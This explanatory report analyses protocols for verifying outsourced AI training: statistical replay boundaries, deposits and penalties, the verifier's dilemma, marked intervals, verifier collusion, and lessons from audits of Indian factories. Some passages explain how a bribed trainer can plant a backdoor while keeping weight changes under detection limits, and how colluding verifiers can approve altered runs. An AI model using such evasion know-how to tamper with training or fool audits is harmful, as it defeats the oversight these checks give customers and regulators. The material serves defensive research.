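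A percentile profile contains more information than a distance. Suppose there are four weights. Differences of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a distance of √4 = 2, and so do differences of 0, 0, 0 and 2. A distance test can't tell these apart, but percentile profiles can, because the largest difference is 1 in the first list and 2 in the second. A change aimed at a few weights might look like the second list.

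To find out what honest profiles look like, somebody has to train honestly for a short time before the contract begins and replay the result on many devices. Su and colleagues used ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. For each weight they kept the largest difference that appeared on any device in any interval, and then took the percentiles of those maxima. The deployed boundary is three times as high, to leave a margin for honest runs that the calibration didn't foresee. If A(p) and R(p) are the percentiles of the absolute and relative differences in the interval under test, and a(p) and r(p) are the calibrated values, the interval passes only if

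A(p) ≤ 3 · a(p) and R(p) ≤ 3 · r(p) for all 23 values of p

A run fails the audit if even one percentile exceeds the limit. The committed checkpoints must also match their hashes, and any optimizer state must agree with the replay.

The verifier can compare a random sample of the weights instead of all of them. In one layer with 24.9 million weights, a sample of 200,000 gave nearly the same profile in 0.04 seconds instead of 7.3. The protocol draws both this sample and the intervals after the trainer has committed.

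#### Honest runs

Su and colleagues first tested the boundary without the safety factor. They calibrated it on the first 100 steps of a run and applied it to the next 3,000, in seven configurations covering two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. The highest false rejection rate for either profile was 0.433%, or 13 steps in 3,000.

They then added the factor of three and reused boundaries in settings other than those they were calibrated for. Changing the GPU caused no false rejections in 1,000 intervals per combination, and changing the length of the texts or the layers being trained caused at most one. Changing the dataset was riskier, since a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest intervals from a set of general instructions, though the reverse caused no false rejections. At that rate, an honest trainer facing 20 replays would fail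 about one time in five, so the parties to a contract should calibrate on the data they will use.

#### Dishonest runs

Shortcuts such as leaving out a tenth of each batch were easy to detect, as were changes to part of the input. The differences exceeded the boundary in every affected interval, at lengths from 1 to 4,000 steps, and in no honest ones. In affected one-step intervals, the differences were typically at least 700 times the boundary.

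The harder test used the trainer that knows the limit and stays within it. With no check, it changed 86 of 100 chosen predictions in Qwen3-4B and all 100 in each of the two classifiers. Under OVIG's boundary it changed none at any length from 1 to 2,000 steps, including the length at which the distance test let it change all 100 on Qwen3-4B. Zero successes in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. Su and colleagues used their own simplified version of the distance test, not the full proof-of-learning protocol. All of these results are for intervals that the verifier replays.

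#### Computing costs

Su and colleagues estimated how much computation verification would add to a million steps of training on one layer of Qwen3-4B, with a committee of five verifiers. Checking 5% of the intervals, each 2,000 steps long, would add 14.3%. With one-step intervals, total computation would rise to about 16 times that of unverified training, because the trainer would have to hash far more checkpoints and the verifiers would have to load and authenticate far more of them. Neither figure includes the computation needed for calibration.

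The 14.3% may be optimistic. Five verifiers who each replay 5% of the run repeat a quarter of its steps between them, so the estimate holds only if a replayed step takes not much more than half the computation of a training step. A customer might do better to plan for 25%. Su and colleagues also calculated that the 2024 rounding log would add 4.75 times as much computation as OVIG and need about 1,150 times as much storage.

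#### Where the boundary may fail

The boundary summarises past honest runs. There is no proof that the next honest run will fall inside it or that every harmful run will fall outside. Su and colleagues warn that it may stop being valid after a substantial change to the model, training method, software or hardware. The boundary also depends on honest calibration, because differences inflated during calibration would raise the limit for the whole contract.

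OVIG covers only deviations that show up in the gradients. Su and colleagues exclude attacks aimed directly at the optimizer state. Exact replay does not have this limitation when the verifier compares the full state.

The models were also small. The largest had four billion parameters, and most tests trained only one or a few of its layers. Frontier developers train far larger models on thousands of chips, where communication between chips adds more ways to reorder a sum. Honest differences might be larger there, and nobody has yet shown how large a deliberate change could go undetected within a boundary calibrated on such a run.

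## Making honest training the most profitable choice

A verifier that replays 20 of the 1,000 intervals in the $1,000 contract will miss a single altered interval 98% of the time, however good its test for each interval is. A customer can accept those odds if cheating is unprofitable. A trainer that weighs its options will stay honest as long as honesty has the higher expected payoff, which is the average over all possible random draws. The customer can change that average through the reward, the deposit and the number of checks. A scheme that makes honesty the most profitable choice is called incentive-compatible.

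The idea comes from the economics of law enforcement. In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) assumed that the public chooses how severely to punish offenders and, through its spending on police and courts, how likely they are to be caught. In his model people offend when the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment, so a heavy punishment can make up for rare detection. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studied contracts in which only one party knows an outcome unless somebody pays to verify it. A customer who has to pay for every replay is in much the same position as the uninformed party.

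### Two expected payoffs

Su and colleagues apply this reasoning to their protocol, OVIG. The customer sets aside a reward R, and the trainer puts up a deposit. If every replayed interval passes, the trainer gets the reward and its deposit back. If any interval fails, the trainer gets no reward and loses an amount L of its deposit.

Let C be the cost of honest training and e the chance that an honest run fails because of rounding differences. An honest trainer can expect

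(1 − e)R − C − eL

A trainer that deviates spends C′ instead of C, and the verifiers detect the deviation with probability p. If they don't, the trainer also collects a private value V, such as a bribe for planting a backdoor. It can expect

(1 − p)(R + V) − C′ − pL

Subtracting the second payoff from the first and collecting the terms shows that honesty pays better when

(p − e)(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − p)V

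A failed check costs the trainer both the reward and the deposit, and p − e is how much likelier that becomes when it deviates. On the right are the compute it saves and the private value it collects if nobody notices. Solving for L gives the deposit that the customer should demand:

L > [(C − C′) + (1 − p)V] / (p − e) − R

If p is no larger than e, no deposit is large enough. That is too pessimistic, because the formula treats a dishonest trainer as immune to false rejection. A trainer that alters one interval trains the other 999 honestly, and any of those can fail by accident too. Counting this risk changes p − e to p(1 − e), which is above zero whenever the verifiers have any chance of detecting the deviation. (It also multiplies the V term by 1 − e.)

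Su and colleagues calculated deposits for a million steps of training on one layer of Qwen3-4B, with five verifiers.

| Share of intervals checked | Verifiers' cost, 2,000-step intervals | Deposit, 2,000-step intervals | Deposit, one-step intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.24 | $2,436 | $2,482 |
| 5% | $6.20 | $493 | $722 |
| 10% | $12.40 | $256 | $714 |
| 15% | $18.60 | $181 | $868 |

With long intervals, checking ten times as many of them cuts the deposit to about a tenth. With one-step intervals, the deposit starts to rise again when 15% are checked, because the penalty also has to cover the verifiers' fee, and their work costs $706 at that rate. Su and colleagues recommend 2,000-step intervals with 5% or 10% of them checked.

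All of these deposits fit the formula of $24.34 divided by the share checked, plus the verifiers' cost. The $24.34 is roughly the price of the training run plus blockchain fees. So the calculation seems to combine the savings from skipping the whole run with the chance of catching a single bad interval. No trainer could save that much and face so low a chance of being caught, because one that skipped the whole run would fail the first replay. The deposits are therefore larger than needed to deter trainers that only want to save money.

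The deposits are tiny for trainers with a private motive to alter the training. The formula doesn't appear to include V, the value of an alteration to the trainer. Ignoring the reward, the deposits for 2,000-step intervals would deter a trainer from altering one interval only if the alteration was worth less than about $25 to $32 to them.

### The contract with a lazy trainer and with a bribed one

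In the running example, much depends on the trainer's motive. The reward is $1,000, honest training costs $500, and the verifier replays 20 of 1,000 intervals. We assume for now that honest runs never fail.

A trainer that skips 200 intervals saves $100, but the verifier catches it 98.9% of the time. Its expected payment is therefore 1.1% of the $1,000 reward, or $11. After spending $400 on the other intervals, it can expect to lose $389, whereas honest work earns a $500 profit. Skipping one interval saves 50 cents but lowers the expected payment by $20, and skipping all of them saves $500 but forfeits the full $1,000. The customer doesn't need a deposit in this example because the trainer already risks losing a reward well above the cost of the work.

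Now suppose somebody offers the trainer $1 million to alter one interval. The trainer does all the other work honestly and saves nothing. The chance of detection is 2%, and the customer would need

L > (0.98 × $1,000,000) / 0.02 − $1,000 = $48,999,000

or about $49 million on a $1,000 contract.

The more a lazy trainer saves, the more likely it is to be caught. This is true even of shortcuts that look subtle. Dropping a tenth of every batch saves at most $50 and makes every interval wrong, so a single replay exposes it. A hidden change, however, can be worth a great deal of money even if it takes very few steps. In the benchmark experiment by Su and colleagues, the tampering trainer needed one stretch of 100 steps, out of 10,000, for each answer it changed. In the contract, that would be ten of the 1,000 intervals, so the verifier would catch it about 18% of the time, and the deposit would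 still have to be around $4.4 million.

### Proof-of-learning for trainers that want to save money

Zhao and colleagues ask how few checks are enough to deter a lazy trainer. In their market, trainers race to finish a job on a blockchain, and only the first to submit a result can earn the reward. A trainer that skips work therefore saves time as well as money, and may win a race it would otherwise have lost.

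Write T for the number of intervals (Zhao and colleagues call them stages), M for the cost of training all of them, and ρ for the share the trainer trains honestly. A skipped interval costs the trainer nothing. P(ρ) is the chance that no rival has finished by the time the trainer submits, and Q(ρ) is the chance of passing verification when the trainer chooses the skipped intervals as cleverly as it can. A trainer that fails pays a penalty of γ times the reward. Its expected payoff is

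u(ρ) = P(ρ) · [Q(ρ) − γ(1 − Q(ρ))] · R − M · ∫₀^ρ P(x) dx

The part in square brackets weighs the reward for passing against the penalty for failing. The integral adds up the cost of the work. A trainer stops as soon as a rival finishes, so it pays for each piece of work only if it is still in the race when it gets there. Without competition P is always 1, and the payoff becomes

u(ρ) = [Q(ρ) − γ(1 − Q(ρ))] · R − ρM

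Zhao and colleagues want a scheme to have two properties. An honest trainer should expect to make money (u(1) > 0), which economists call individual rationality. Skipping any of the training should also pay less than full honesty (u(ρ) < u(1) for every ρ below 1). They call this second property basic incentive security. Both definitions assume that the verifier is honest.

#### How many checks

Two theorems give numbers of checks that guarantee both properties. Let α be the number of intervals the verifier checks, κ the chance that checking a bad interval exposes it, and β = M/R the cost of training as a share of the reward. The parameter λ measures the strength of the competition. It is the fastest proportional rate at which P falls as the trainer does more of the work.

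If there is no penalty, the reward has to be slightly more than an honest trainer needs to make money, and the verifier has to check

α ≥ max{ 2(λ + β)/(βκ), 2 ln(T/β)/κ }

intervals. If a failed check costs the trainer γR, the reward only has to make honest training profitable, and

α > max{ β/(γκ), λ/κ }

is enough. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of T without a penalty and doesn't depend on T at all with one.

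In a run of 1,000 intervals with a reward of twice the cost and no competition, β = ½ and λ = 0. In the full scheme κ is also ½, because the run contains planted, harmless deviations that keep verifiers attentive, and a trainer can pass off a bad interval as one of these half the time. Without a penalty, the second term is larger, at 2 × ln(2,000)/½ = 30.4, so the verifier checks 31 intervals. With a penalty equal to the reward, the bound is 1 and the verifier must check more than that, so it checks 2. In a run of a million intervals, the verifier checks 59 without the penalty and 2 with it.

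Competition has little effect on the number of checks needed in this example. Suppose rivals are so fast that an honest trainer finishes first only 37% of the time, and P falls at a steady relative rate (λ = 1). The theorems then require 31 checks without a penalty and 3 with one.

These numbers are sufficient, but smaller ones can work. Without competition, if doing none of the work pays less than doing all of it, then doing part of it also pays less than doing all of it, because the payoff curve bends upwards between the two extremes. So it is enough to consider a trainer that does no work. In the $1,000 contract with κ = ½, this trainer expects $500 with one check, the same as from honest work. Two checks cut that to $250, so two are enough even without a penalty. With a penalty of $1,000, a single check brings the expected payoff to zero. The larger figure of 31 comes from a proof that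 covers many forms of competition.

#### The experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme by training small image classifiers on the standard CIFAR and MNIST datasets. Each run had 1,000 one-epoch intervals. Five verifiers each checked the same 1 to 50 intervals. The reward was twice the cost, and there was no penalty.

In simulations, some cheating trainers submitted a model they already had, a model stolen from another trainer, a random record or the result of an altered training process. None of them passed, because every interval in their records was wrong. Trainers that did part of the work honestly sometimes passed. When trainers faced no competition, honest training still earned the most, even if the verifiers checked only one interval. With ten or more checks, a trainer lost money unless it did at least 90% of the work, and with 50, the verifiers caught almost all partial cheats.

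With 50 checks, training took 2,782 seconds and each verifier needed 171 seconds, or 6.1% of the training time. Five verifiers together needed about 31%. Each verifier also had to receive 333 megabytes for MNIST (14% of all the data the training generated) and 658 megabytes for CIFAR (18%). That share matters more for large models, whose checkpoints are slow to send.

The experiments confirm that the checks work and that the arithmetic is correct. They can't show how real companies would respond to the incentives, because the cheaters were programs and the payoffs came from the same formula as the theorems. The tests also ran on one computer, which avoided rounding differences between machines. The model assumes that honest runs always pass. For mixed equipment, Zhao and colleagues suggest using high precision and a tolerance too small for a cheater to exploit.

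*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) develops the scheme further for a working blockchain. Trainers earn a reward for the task and a separate block reward, which shrinks in proportion to the share of intervals they skip. A trainer that skips a tenth of the intervals therefore loses a tenth of the block reward, even if it passes every check. This makes skipping less attractive without additional replays. But a trainer that does all the work and alters a small part of it loses hardly any of the block reward.

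### What happens when the trainer has something else to gain

The payoff in Zhao and colleagues' theorems doesn't include V, so in the $1,000 contract their conditions can hold even when a very small bribe is enough to corrupt the trainer. With 31 checks and no penalty, the chance of exposing a single altered interval is 31/1,000 × ½, or 1.55%. The trainer's expected loss is $15.50 of its reward, so a $16 bribe makes altering the interval profitable. With two checks and a $1,000 penalty, the chance is 0.1% and the expected loss is $2. The scheme is incentive-secure in both cases because the definition only covers trainers that want to save money.

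Zhao and colleagues recognise the problem and discuss it in an appendix. They prove that if a trainer cheats in more than

(2T/α) · ln(1/ε)

intervals, it gets past a verifier with probability at most ε. With 1,000 intervals, 50 checks and ε = 1%, the threshold is about 184 intervals. If corrupting fewer than that can't do much damage, they argue, then any model that passes is effectively correct.

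That is a strong assumption. Changing the ten answers in the benchmark experiment by Su and colleagues took at most 1,000 of the 10,000 steps, or 100 of the 1,000 intervals, which is well below the threshold. The model's average scores hardly changed. So the model can be effectively correct in the sense most users care about and still give the answers that somebody paid for. The proposition is more reassuring about crude sabotage that spoils the whole model.

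### The limits of penalties

The customer has to set the deposit before the contract starts, and V, the gain from cheating, is the number it knows least about. Computing time has a published price, but the customer can only guess what a competitor or a foreign government would pay for a backdoor in its model. The required deposit rises in proportion to V, so if the customer underestimates V by a factor of ten, the deposit will be too small by about the same factor.

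The inequality also assumes that the trainer collects V only if the deviation passes. That makes sense for a contractor whose customer rejects the model after a failed check. But a developer that trains its own model may release it and profit from it before any verifier has finished. In that case, V belongs on the right-hand side without the factor 1 − p. Even if the verifier replays the whole run and catches every deviation, the penalty would have to exceed V − R, which is $999,000 in the case of the bribe.

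It isn't always clear whose payoff matters. Su and colleagues assume that all participants are economically rational and maximise their expected payoff. A company may fit that description while one of its employees isn't rational or maximises a different payoff. Zhao and colleagues cite an intern who attacked the training of a language model at ByteDance. The company reportedly sought $1.1 million in damages from the intern. A deposit gives the company a reason to supervise its staff, but an employee who takes a bribe doesn't lose the deposit.

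Large penalties also have to be collectable. Zhao and colleagues observe that an infinite penalty would make the problem trivial, except that the trainer would first have to deposit an infinite amount of money. A finite deposit can be almost as impractical. Few trainers could raise $49 million, for example, and at 5% annual interest, locking it up for a month would cost about $204,000, so none would take a job with a profit of $500.

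#### Honest trainers and large deposits

Even a trainer with unlimited money should refuse a large enough deposit, because it could lose the money by accident. Su and colleagues suggest assuming that an honest run fails 0.5% of the time, which they consider cautious. With $49 million at stake, the expected loss is $245,000.

The same calculation gives the largest deposit an honest trainer could accept. In the $1,000 contract, it earns the reward with probability 99.5% and spends $500, so it has $495 to set against the risk:

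0.005 × L < $495, so L < $99,000

A $99,000 deposit, with 20 replays, deters a trainer from altering one interval only if the alteration is worth less than about $2,000. The customer can't deter more valuable alterations by demanding a larger deposit, because honest trainers would leave before dishonest ones, who have the bribe to compensate them for the risk.

False rejections therefore do more harm than the inequality first suggests. Halving the false rejection rate roughly doubles the deposit that honest trainers can bear. Exact replay could in principle bring the rate close to zero, which is another reason to use it when the stakes are high. Faulty hardware and lost files would still put some honest trainers' deposits at risk.

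### More checks, better records, larger liability

The customer can replay more intervals instead of asking for a larger deposit. The table shows the trade-off for the trainer with a $1 million bribe to alter one interval, again ignoring false rejections.

| Intervals replayed | Cost of replays | Chance of catching one altered interval | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10 | 2% | $49 million |
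| 100 | $50 | 10% | $9 million |
| 500 | $250 | 50% | $1 million |
| 900 | $450 | 90% | $110,000 |
| 1,000 | $500 | 100% | none |

The deposit becomes affordable only when the verifier repeats nearly the whole training run. That may be worth it for a small fine-tuning job with a lot at stake. For example, a bank that spends $500 on a model that will handle millions of dollars in loans should probably pay for the full replay. For a frontier model, each verifier on a committee would have to do a second training run of the same size.

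Keeping a finer record takes fewer resources than replaying more. The program in *Training Witnesses* records every training step and repeats a small share of them, and repeating more makes it more likely to reject a bad run. But if only one step is altered, the chance that it is replayed is just the share of steps repeated, which was 1% in the tests. At that rate, deterring the bribed trainer would require a deposit of about $99 million.

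A record could also help the verifier decide which parts of training to check first. Zhao and colleagues propose that the trainer publish a compressed version of every checkpoint, made with a random projection. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection roughly preserves the distances between checkpoints if it keeps enough numbers. A verifier could then see how far the weights moved in every interval without downloading the full checkpoints, and start by replaying the intervals where they moved unusually far. The projection depends on a hash of the finished record, so the trainer can't tailor its updates to it.

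Zhao and colleagues leave the details of this idea to later work, and it works only if harmful updates are large. It is close to the rule in the original proof-of-learning scheme, which they criticise for giving cheats a fixed target. A trainer could keep its changes within the normal range, much as the trainers that got past Su and colleagues' distance test did. A customer who adopted the compressed records would still need the random draw, because the records would add protection mainly against abrupt changes.

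The remaining option is liability beyond the deposit, such as fines or damages. Nobody has to lock up this money in advance, so a large penalty no longer prices honest trainers out at the start, although they still risk a false rejection. The loss of future customers has a similar effect. But a trainer can't lose more than it has, so if a company with $5 million in assets faces a $49 million fine, the part it can't pay doesn't deter it. With a 2% chance of detection, the threat of losing everything outweighs only bribes of up to about $102,000.

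Liability can also raise the chance of detection, because it can continue after the 20 replays. If someone discovers a backdoor two years later, a verifier can use the committed checkpoints to replay the intervals that the draw missed. The trainer has to keep all 14 terabytes of checkpoints for those two years, and a contract would have to treat their loss as a failed check. Somebody also has to notice the backdoor, and the trainer has to still be in business and within reach of a court.

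## Making sure that verifiers and auditors really check

The calculations above assume that somebody replays the chosen intervals and reports the results truthfully. But the replays in the $1,000 contract cost $10, and a verifier on a fixed fee could keep that money by approving the run without looking at it. An auditor whom the developer hires and pays has a further reason to approve, because a lenient auditor is more likely to get the next job.

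### The verifier's dilemma

If the reward and the deposit deter all cheating, every replay confirms the trainer's record, and a verifier that approves every record without checking is always right. Since replaying costs money and never changes the verdict, a self-interested verifier stops doing it. Once trainers realise this, cheating becomes profitable again. Zhao and colleagues call this the verifier's dilemma, a term from earlier research on blockchains.

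They also prove that if verifiers report only "success" or "fail", checking costs them something, and honest runs always pass, then no system of payments has a Nash equilibrium in which the trainer always trains honestly and the verifiers always check. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

To prove this, assume that such an equilibrium exists, and consider one of the verifiers. The trainer is honest, so this verifier always reports "success" after checking. If it sends the same report without checking, all the payments stay the same and it saves the cost of the replays. It therefore gains by not checking, which contradicts the assumption.

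Heavier fines for verifiers that approve bad runs don't help, because in the supposed equilibrium there are no bad runs to approve. Hiring five verifiers doesn't help either, because all five can write "success" without checking. Even a customer who does the replays herself has a reason not to check. If she is sure that the trainer is honest, she saves $10 by skipping them.

A bounty for exposing cheats works only if enough trainers cheat. Suppose a verifier in the contract earns $100 more for exposing a cheat than for approving a run. One replay costs 50 cents, so it can't pay for itself unless at least 0.5% of trainers cheat.

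Verifiers may also do only part of the work. Zhao and colleagues calculated the payoffs of a verifier that was supposed to check 50 intervals, for an expected fee of twice the cost, while four others checked honestly. Dishonest trainers skipped a tenth of the training. Even when many trainers were dishonest, 20 to 30 checks were enough to expose most of them, so the verifier had little reason to do the rest. When all trainers were honest, the verifier's payoff was highest if it checked nothing.

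### Marked intervals

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to give verifiers something to find in every run, including honest ones. They first considered slipping fake runs in among the real ones. But a verifier would recognise a completely fake run after one replay and have no reason to continue, while a run with only a few fake intervals costs almost as much to produce as a real one. So they have the trainer mark some intervals within each real run, as follows:

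1. The trainer secretly chooses a random share η of the intervals to mark, half of them with mark A and half with mark B. The rules give every interval three seeds: an ordinary one, one for mark A and one for mark B. The trainer trains each interval honestly with the seed that fits its label.
2. After training, the trainer posts the hashes of its checkpoints and a hash of its list of marks.
3. Five verifiers each contribute a random number. Together, the numbers determine which intervals all five will check.
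4. Each verifier replays an interval with the ordinary seed. If the result matches the checkpoint, it reports "normal". If not, it tries one of the other two seeds, chosen at random. If that one matches, the verifier reports the corresponding mark, and otherwise it reports the other mark.
5. Each verifier posts a hash of its reports, so that nobody can copy them. Once all five hashes are in, the verifiers reveal their reports and the trainer reveals its list.
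6. An interval passes if at least three verifiers agree with the trainer's list. If any checked interval fails, the trainer loses its reward.

The marks don't harm the model, because a marked interval is ordinary training with the data in a different order, and the next interval starts from its result as usual. The theorem no longer applies, because a verifier now has to report a label that it can only determine by replaying the interval.

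With only one kind of mark, a verifier whose first replay didn't match could report "marked" and skip the second replay. A trainer could then pass off all its bad intervals as marked ones. With two kinds, a verifier that guesses the kind is wrong half the time.

The marks bring back a problem that public seeds had solved, because they let the trainer choose among a vast number of valid training paths. In Zhao and colleagues' protocol, the trainer posts the hash of its list of marks only after training, so it could try different marks near the end of the run and keep the model it liked best. The parties can prevent this by drawing the public seed only after the trainer has posted the hash.

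#### What the verifiers earn

A verifier earns a reward R₁ for each mark it identifies correctly and nothing for a correct "normal". For any report that disagrees with the majority, it loses 2R₁. If one replay costs c, a marked interval costs 2c to check and an ordinary one costs c. With an honest trainer, a verifier that follows the rules can expect

ηR₁ − (1 + η)c

per interval. Zhao and colleagues require

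R₁ > c(2/η + 1)

and a share of marks η between 2α/T and one half, where α is the number of intervals checked and T the total. In the $1,000 contract, that range is 4% to 50%. If the trainer marks 20% of the intervals, R₁ must exceed $5.50. The table shows what a verifier can expect per interval if R₁ is $6.

| What the verifier does | Expected payment | Cost of replays | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
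| Follows the rules | $1.20 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Replays once, then guesses the mark | −$0.60 | $0.50 | −$1.10 |
| Always reports "normal" without a replay | −$2.40 | none | −$2.40 |
| Always reports mark A without a replay | −$10.20 | none | −$10.20 |

Honest checking is clearly the best choice, but the customer pays for it. Five verifiers with 20 intervals each would earn $120 between them, or 12% of the contract price. A single verifier that everyone trusted would need only $10 of computing.

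Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the reward can be as low as 1.75 times the cost of a replay, but this seems to be a slip. Their derivation first counts two replays for a marked interval, but the final formula counts only one and a half. With two, the minimum is 2.25 times the cost, or three times if no more than half the intervals are marked, as the protocol assumes. Counting two also fits the 6.1% of training time that each verifier needed in their tests, since checking 5% of the intervals with a fifth of them marked should take 5% × 1.2 = 6%. The contract's $5.50 condition is strict enough to hold either way.

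The incentive also depends on few trainers cheating. When an interval is bad, neither mark is correct, so honest verifiers split at random between the two, and those in the minority lose $12 each. With the numbers in the table, Zhao and colleagues' method guarantees that honest checking is profitable only if no more than about 3% of trainers cheat. A bounty has the opposite weakness, because it gives verifiers a reason to check only if some trainers cheat.

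### Verifiers that collude

A trainer can label a bad interval as mark A and hope that at least three of the five verifiers report A. Each honest verifier does so with probability ½, so if all five are honest, the interval fails half the time. If one verifier colludes with the trainer, only two of the other four have to report A. The interval then fails only if none or one of the four does, which has a probability of (1 + 4)/16 = 5/16. If two verifiers collude, the interval fails only if all three of the others report B, which has a probability of 1/8.

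The customer can compensate by checking more intervals. The table applies Zhao and colleagues' conditions for deterring a trainer that only wants to save money, with 1,000 intervals, a reward of twice the training cost and no competition.

| Colluding verifiers out of five | Chance that a checked bad interval fails | Checks needed without a penalty | Checks needed with a penalty equal to the reward |
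|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 31 | 2 |
| 1 | 5/16 | 49 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 122 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

If three of the five verifiers collude, they can approve anything, so the choice of verifiers matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting verifiers join freely until all the places are full, but one company could then take three places under different names. Drawing the five at random from a list of known organisations would be safer. The chance of drawing at least three that collude with the trainer is about 0.9% if 10% of the listed organisations do so, and about 16% if 30% do.

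The trainer also has to keep its list of marks secret until the verifiers have posted their hashes. Anyone who knows the list can collect the rewards without replaying anything. An honest trainer loses nothing if the list leaks, so the customer would need to require secrecy in the contract.

### Bounties, committees and peer scores

Some systems accept every result by default but give outsiders limited time to challenge it, and pay a bounty to those who succeed. Zhao and colleagues object that opML, a 2024 protocol of this kind, keeps verifiers checking only as long as some minimum share of trainers cheat.

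The theorem rules out an equilibrium in which everyone is always honest, but not one in which trainers occasionally cheat and verifiers occasionally check. That may be tolerable when the cheating is crude. A trainer in the $1,000 contract might be tempted to fake entire runs. If somebody replays one interval in half of its runs, faking earns it $500 on average, the same as honest work. With a $1,000 bounty and a 50-cent replay, an outsider breaks even if one run in 2,000 is fake, a rate a customer could tolerate. But to be sure of finding a single altered interval, the outsider has to replay the whole run for $500, so the bounty covers the cost only if half of all runs contain one.

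Su and colleagues rely on a committee with an odd number of members and assume that most are honest. They leave the selection of members to existing protocols. But if the members are as self-interested as the trainer, most will be honest only if replaying the training pays better than approving it unseen. A vote between "accept" and "reject" does not ensure that by itself. A committee of universities or public agencies might check anyway to protect its reputation. A committee of anonymous companies would need marked intervals or something similar.

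Another method scores verifiers by comparing their reports, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer. Zhao and colleagues took the idea for their vote from *It Takes Two*, a 2024 paper by three of them. However, if there are no marks, verifiers can agree perfectly by all writing "success" without checking. The comparison rewards checking only if the correct report varies in a way that verifiers can't guess.

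*VeriLLM* (2025), a protocol for checking language models' answers rather than their training, requires verifiers to prove that they did the computation. Each verifier repeats the calculation, commits to its intermediate numbers, and then has to reveal the numbers at positions picked at random after the commitment. A verifier that skipped the calculation would almost certainly get them wrong unless it copied them from a partner. In an audit of training, the verifier would have to commit to numbers that the trainer hasn't already revealed in its checkpoints.

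### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Human auditors can also approve without looking, and the firm they audit may be paying them to do so. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for a false report.

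Factories paid about $480 for an audit, although taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Some auditors evidently never took the samples.

The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
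- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

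To see how accurate the old system was, the researchers also had engineers repeat some readings at the other factories towards the end of the second year. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for dust, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

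The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the reduction. Some misreporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, but the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

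The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but there was no separate comparison group for it. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from paying the auditor on the side, and repeated readings would have little effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find clients.

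The regulator later adopted much of the system. It approved random assignment, preset fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the study.

### Applying this to AI auditors

A law that requires AI developers to be audited but lets them choose and pay the auditor would create the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. A regulator could instead assign approved auditors at random and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into.

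Rechecking would be easier for training replays than it was for pollution, because a committed checkpoint stays the same while a factory's emissions can change between visits. If two verifiers replay the same interval and disagree by more than rounding can explain, at least one of them has made a mistake or lied. But guessing would also be easier. A verifier that only reports "pass" will usually be right when most trainers are honest, whereas the auditors in Gujarat had to report measurements that differed from factory to factory. Rechecks of replays would therefore work best together with marked intervals.

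Audits of finished models are harder to score because two competent auditors may search for different faults, and one may find a backdoor that the other misses. If a regulator paid them for agreeing, both would have reason to run only the standard tests. The regulator could instead plant known faults in test models and pay auditors for finding them, much as verifiers are rewarded for finding the marks. That would measure how well auditors find the kinds of fault the regulator has thought of.

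Developers also control access in a way that the factories did not. An engineer with sampling equipment can measure what leaves a chimney or a drain, but an auditor who needs weights, training data or internal records has to ask the developer for them, so a recheck is unlikely to surprise the developer. Commitments help because the developer can't change the files between the two visits without the second auditor noticing.

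Central payment may also do less to make auditors independent in AI than in Gujarat. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year in Gujarat, and they had hundreds of factories to work for. Only a few companies train frontier models. An auditor who displeases one of them may lose consulting work or a future job there, even if a public fund pays the audit fee.

Finally, the factories had good reason to fear an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them, and it punished the worst polluters most severely. Duflo and colleagues expected factories to respond to honest audits only if the penalties cost more than reducing pollution. If nobody penalises an AI developer for a bad report, better-paid and more independent auditors may report more accurately without changing how the developer trains its models.

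## Proving how a model was trained without revealing it

To replay an interval of training, a verifier needs the weights at its start and the batches the trainer used. The trainer may regard both as trade secrets, or the data may contain medical records that the law forbids sharing. A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer convince the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is roughly that the trainer knows a dataset and a sequence of states that match the published hashes, and that each state follows from the previous one by the declared update rule.

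A proof of the whole run also makes the random draw unnecessary. In the $1,000 contract, the proof fails if any of the 1,000 intervals is wrong, so the customer doesn't need a large deposit to deter the trainer from cheating. Anyone can check the proof with little computation, so the customer doesn't need a committee of verifiers either.

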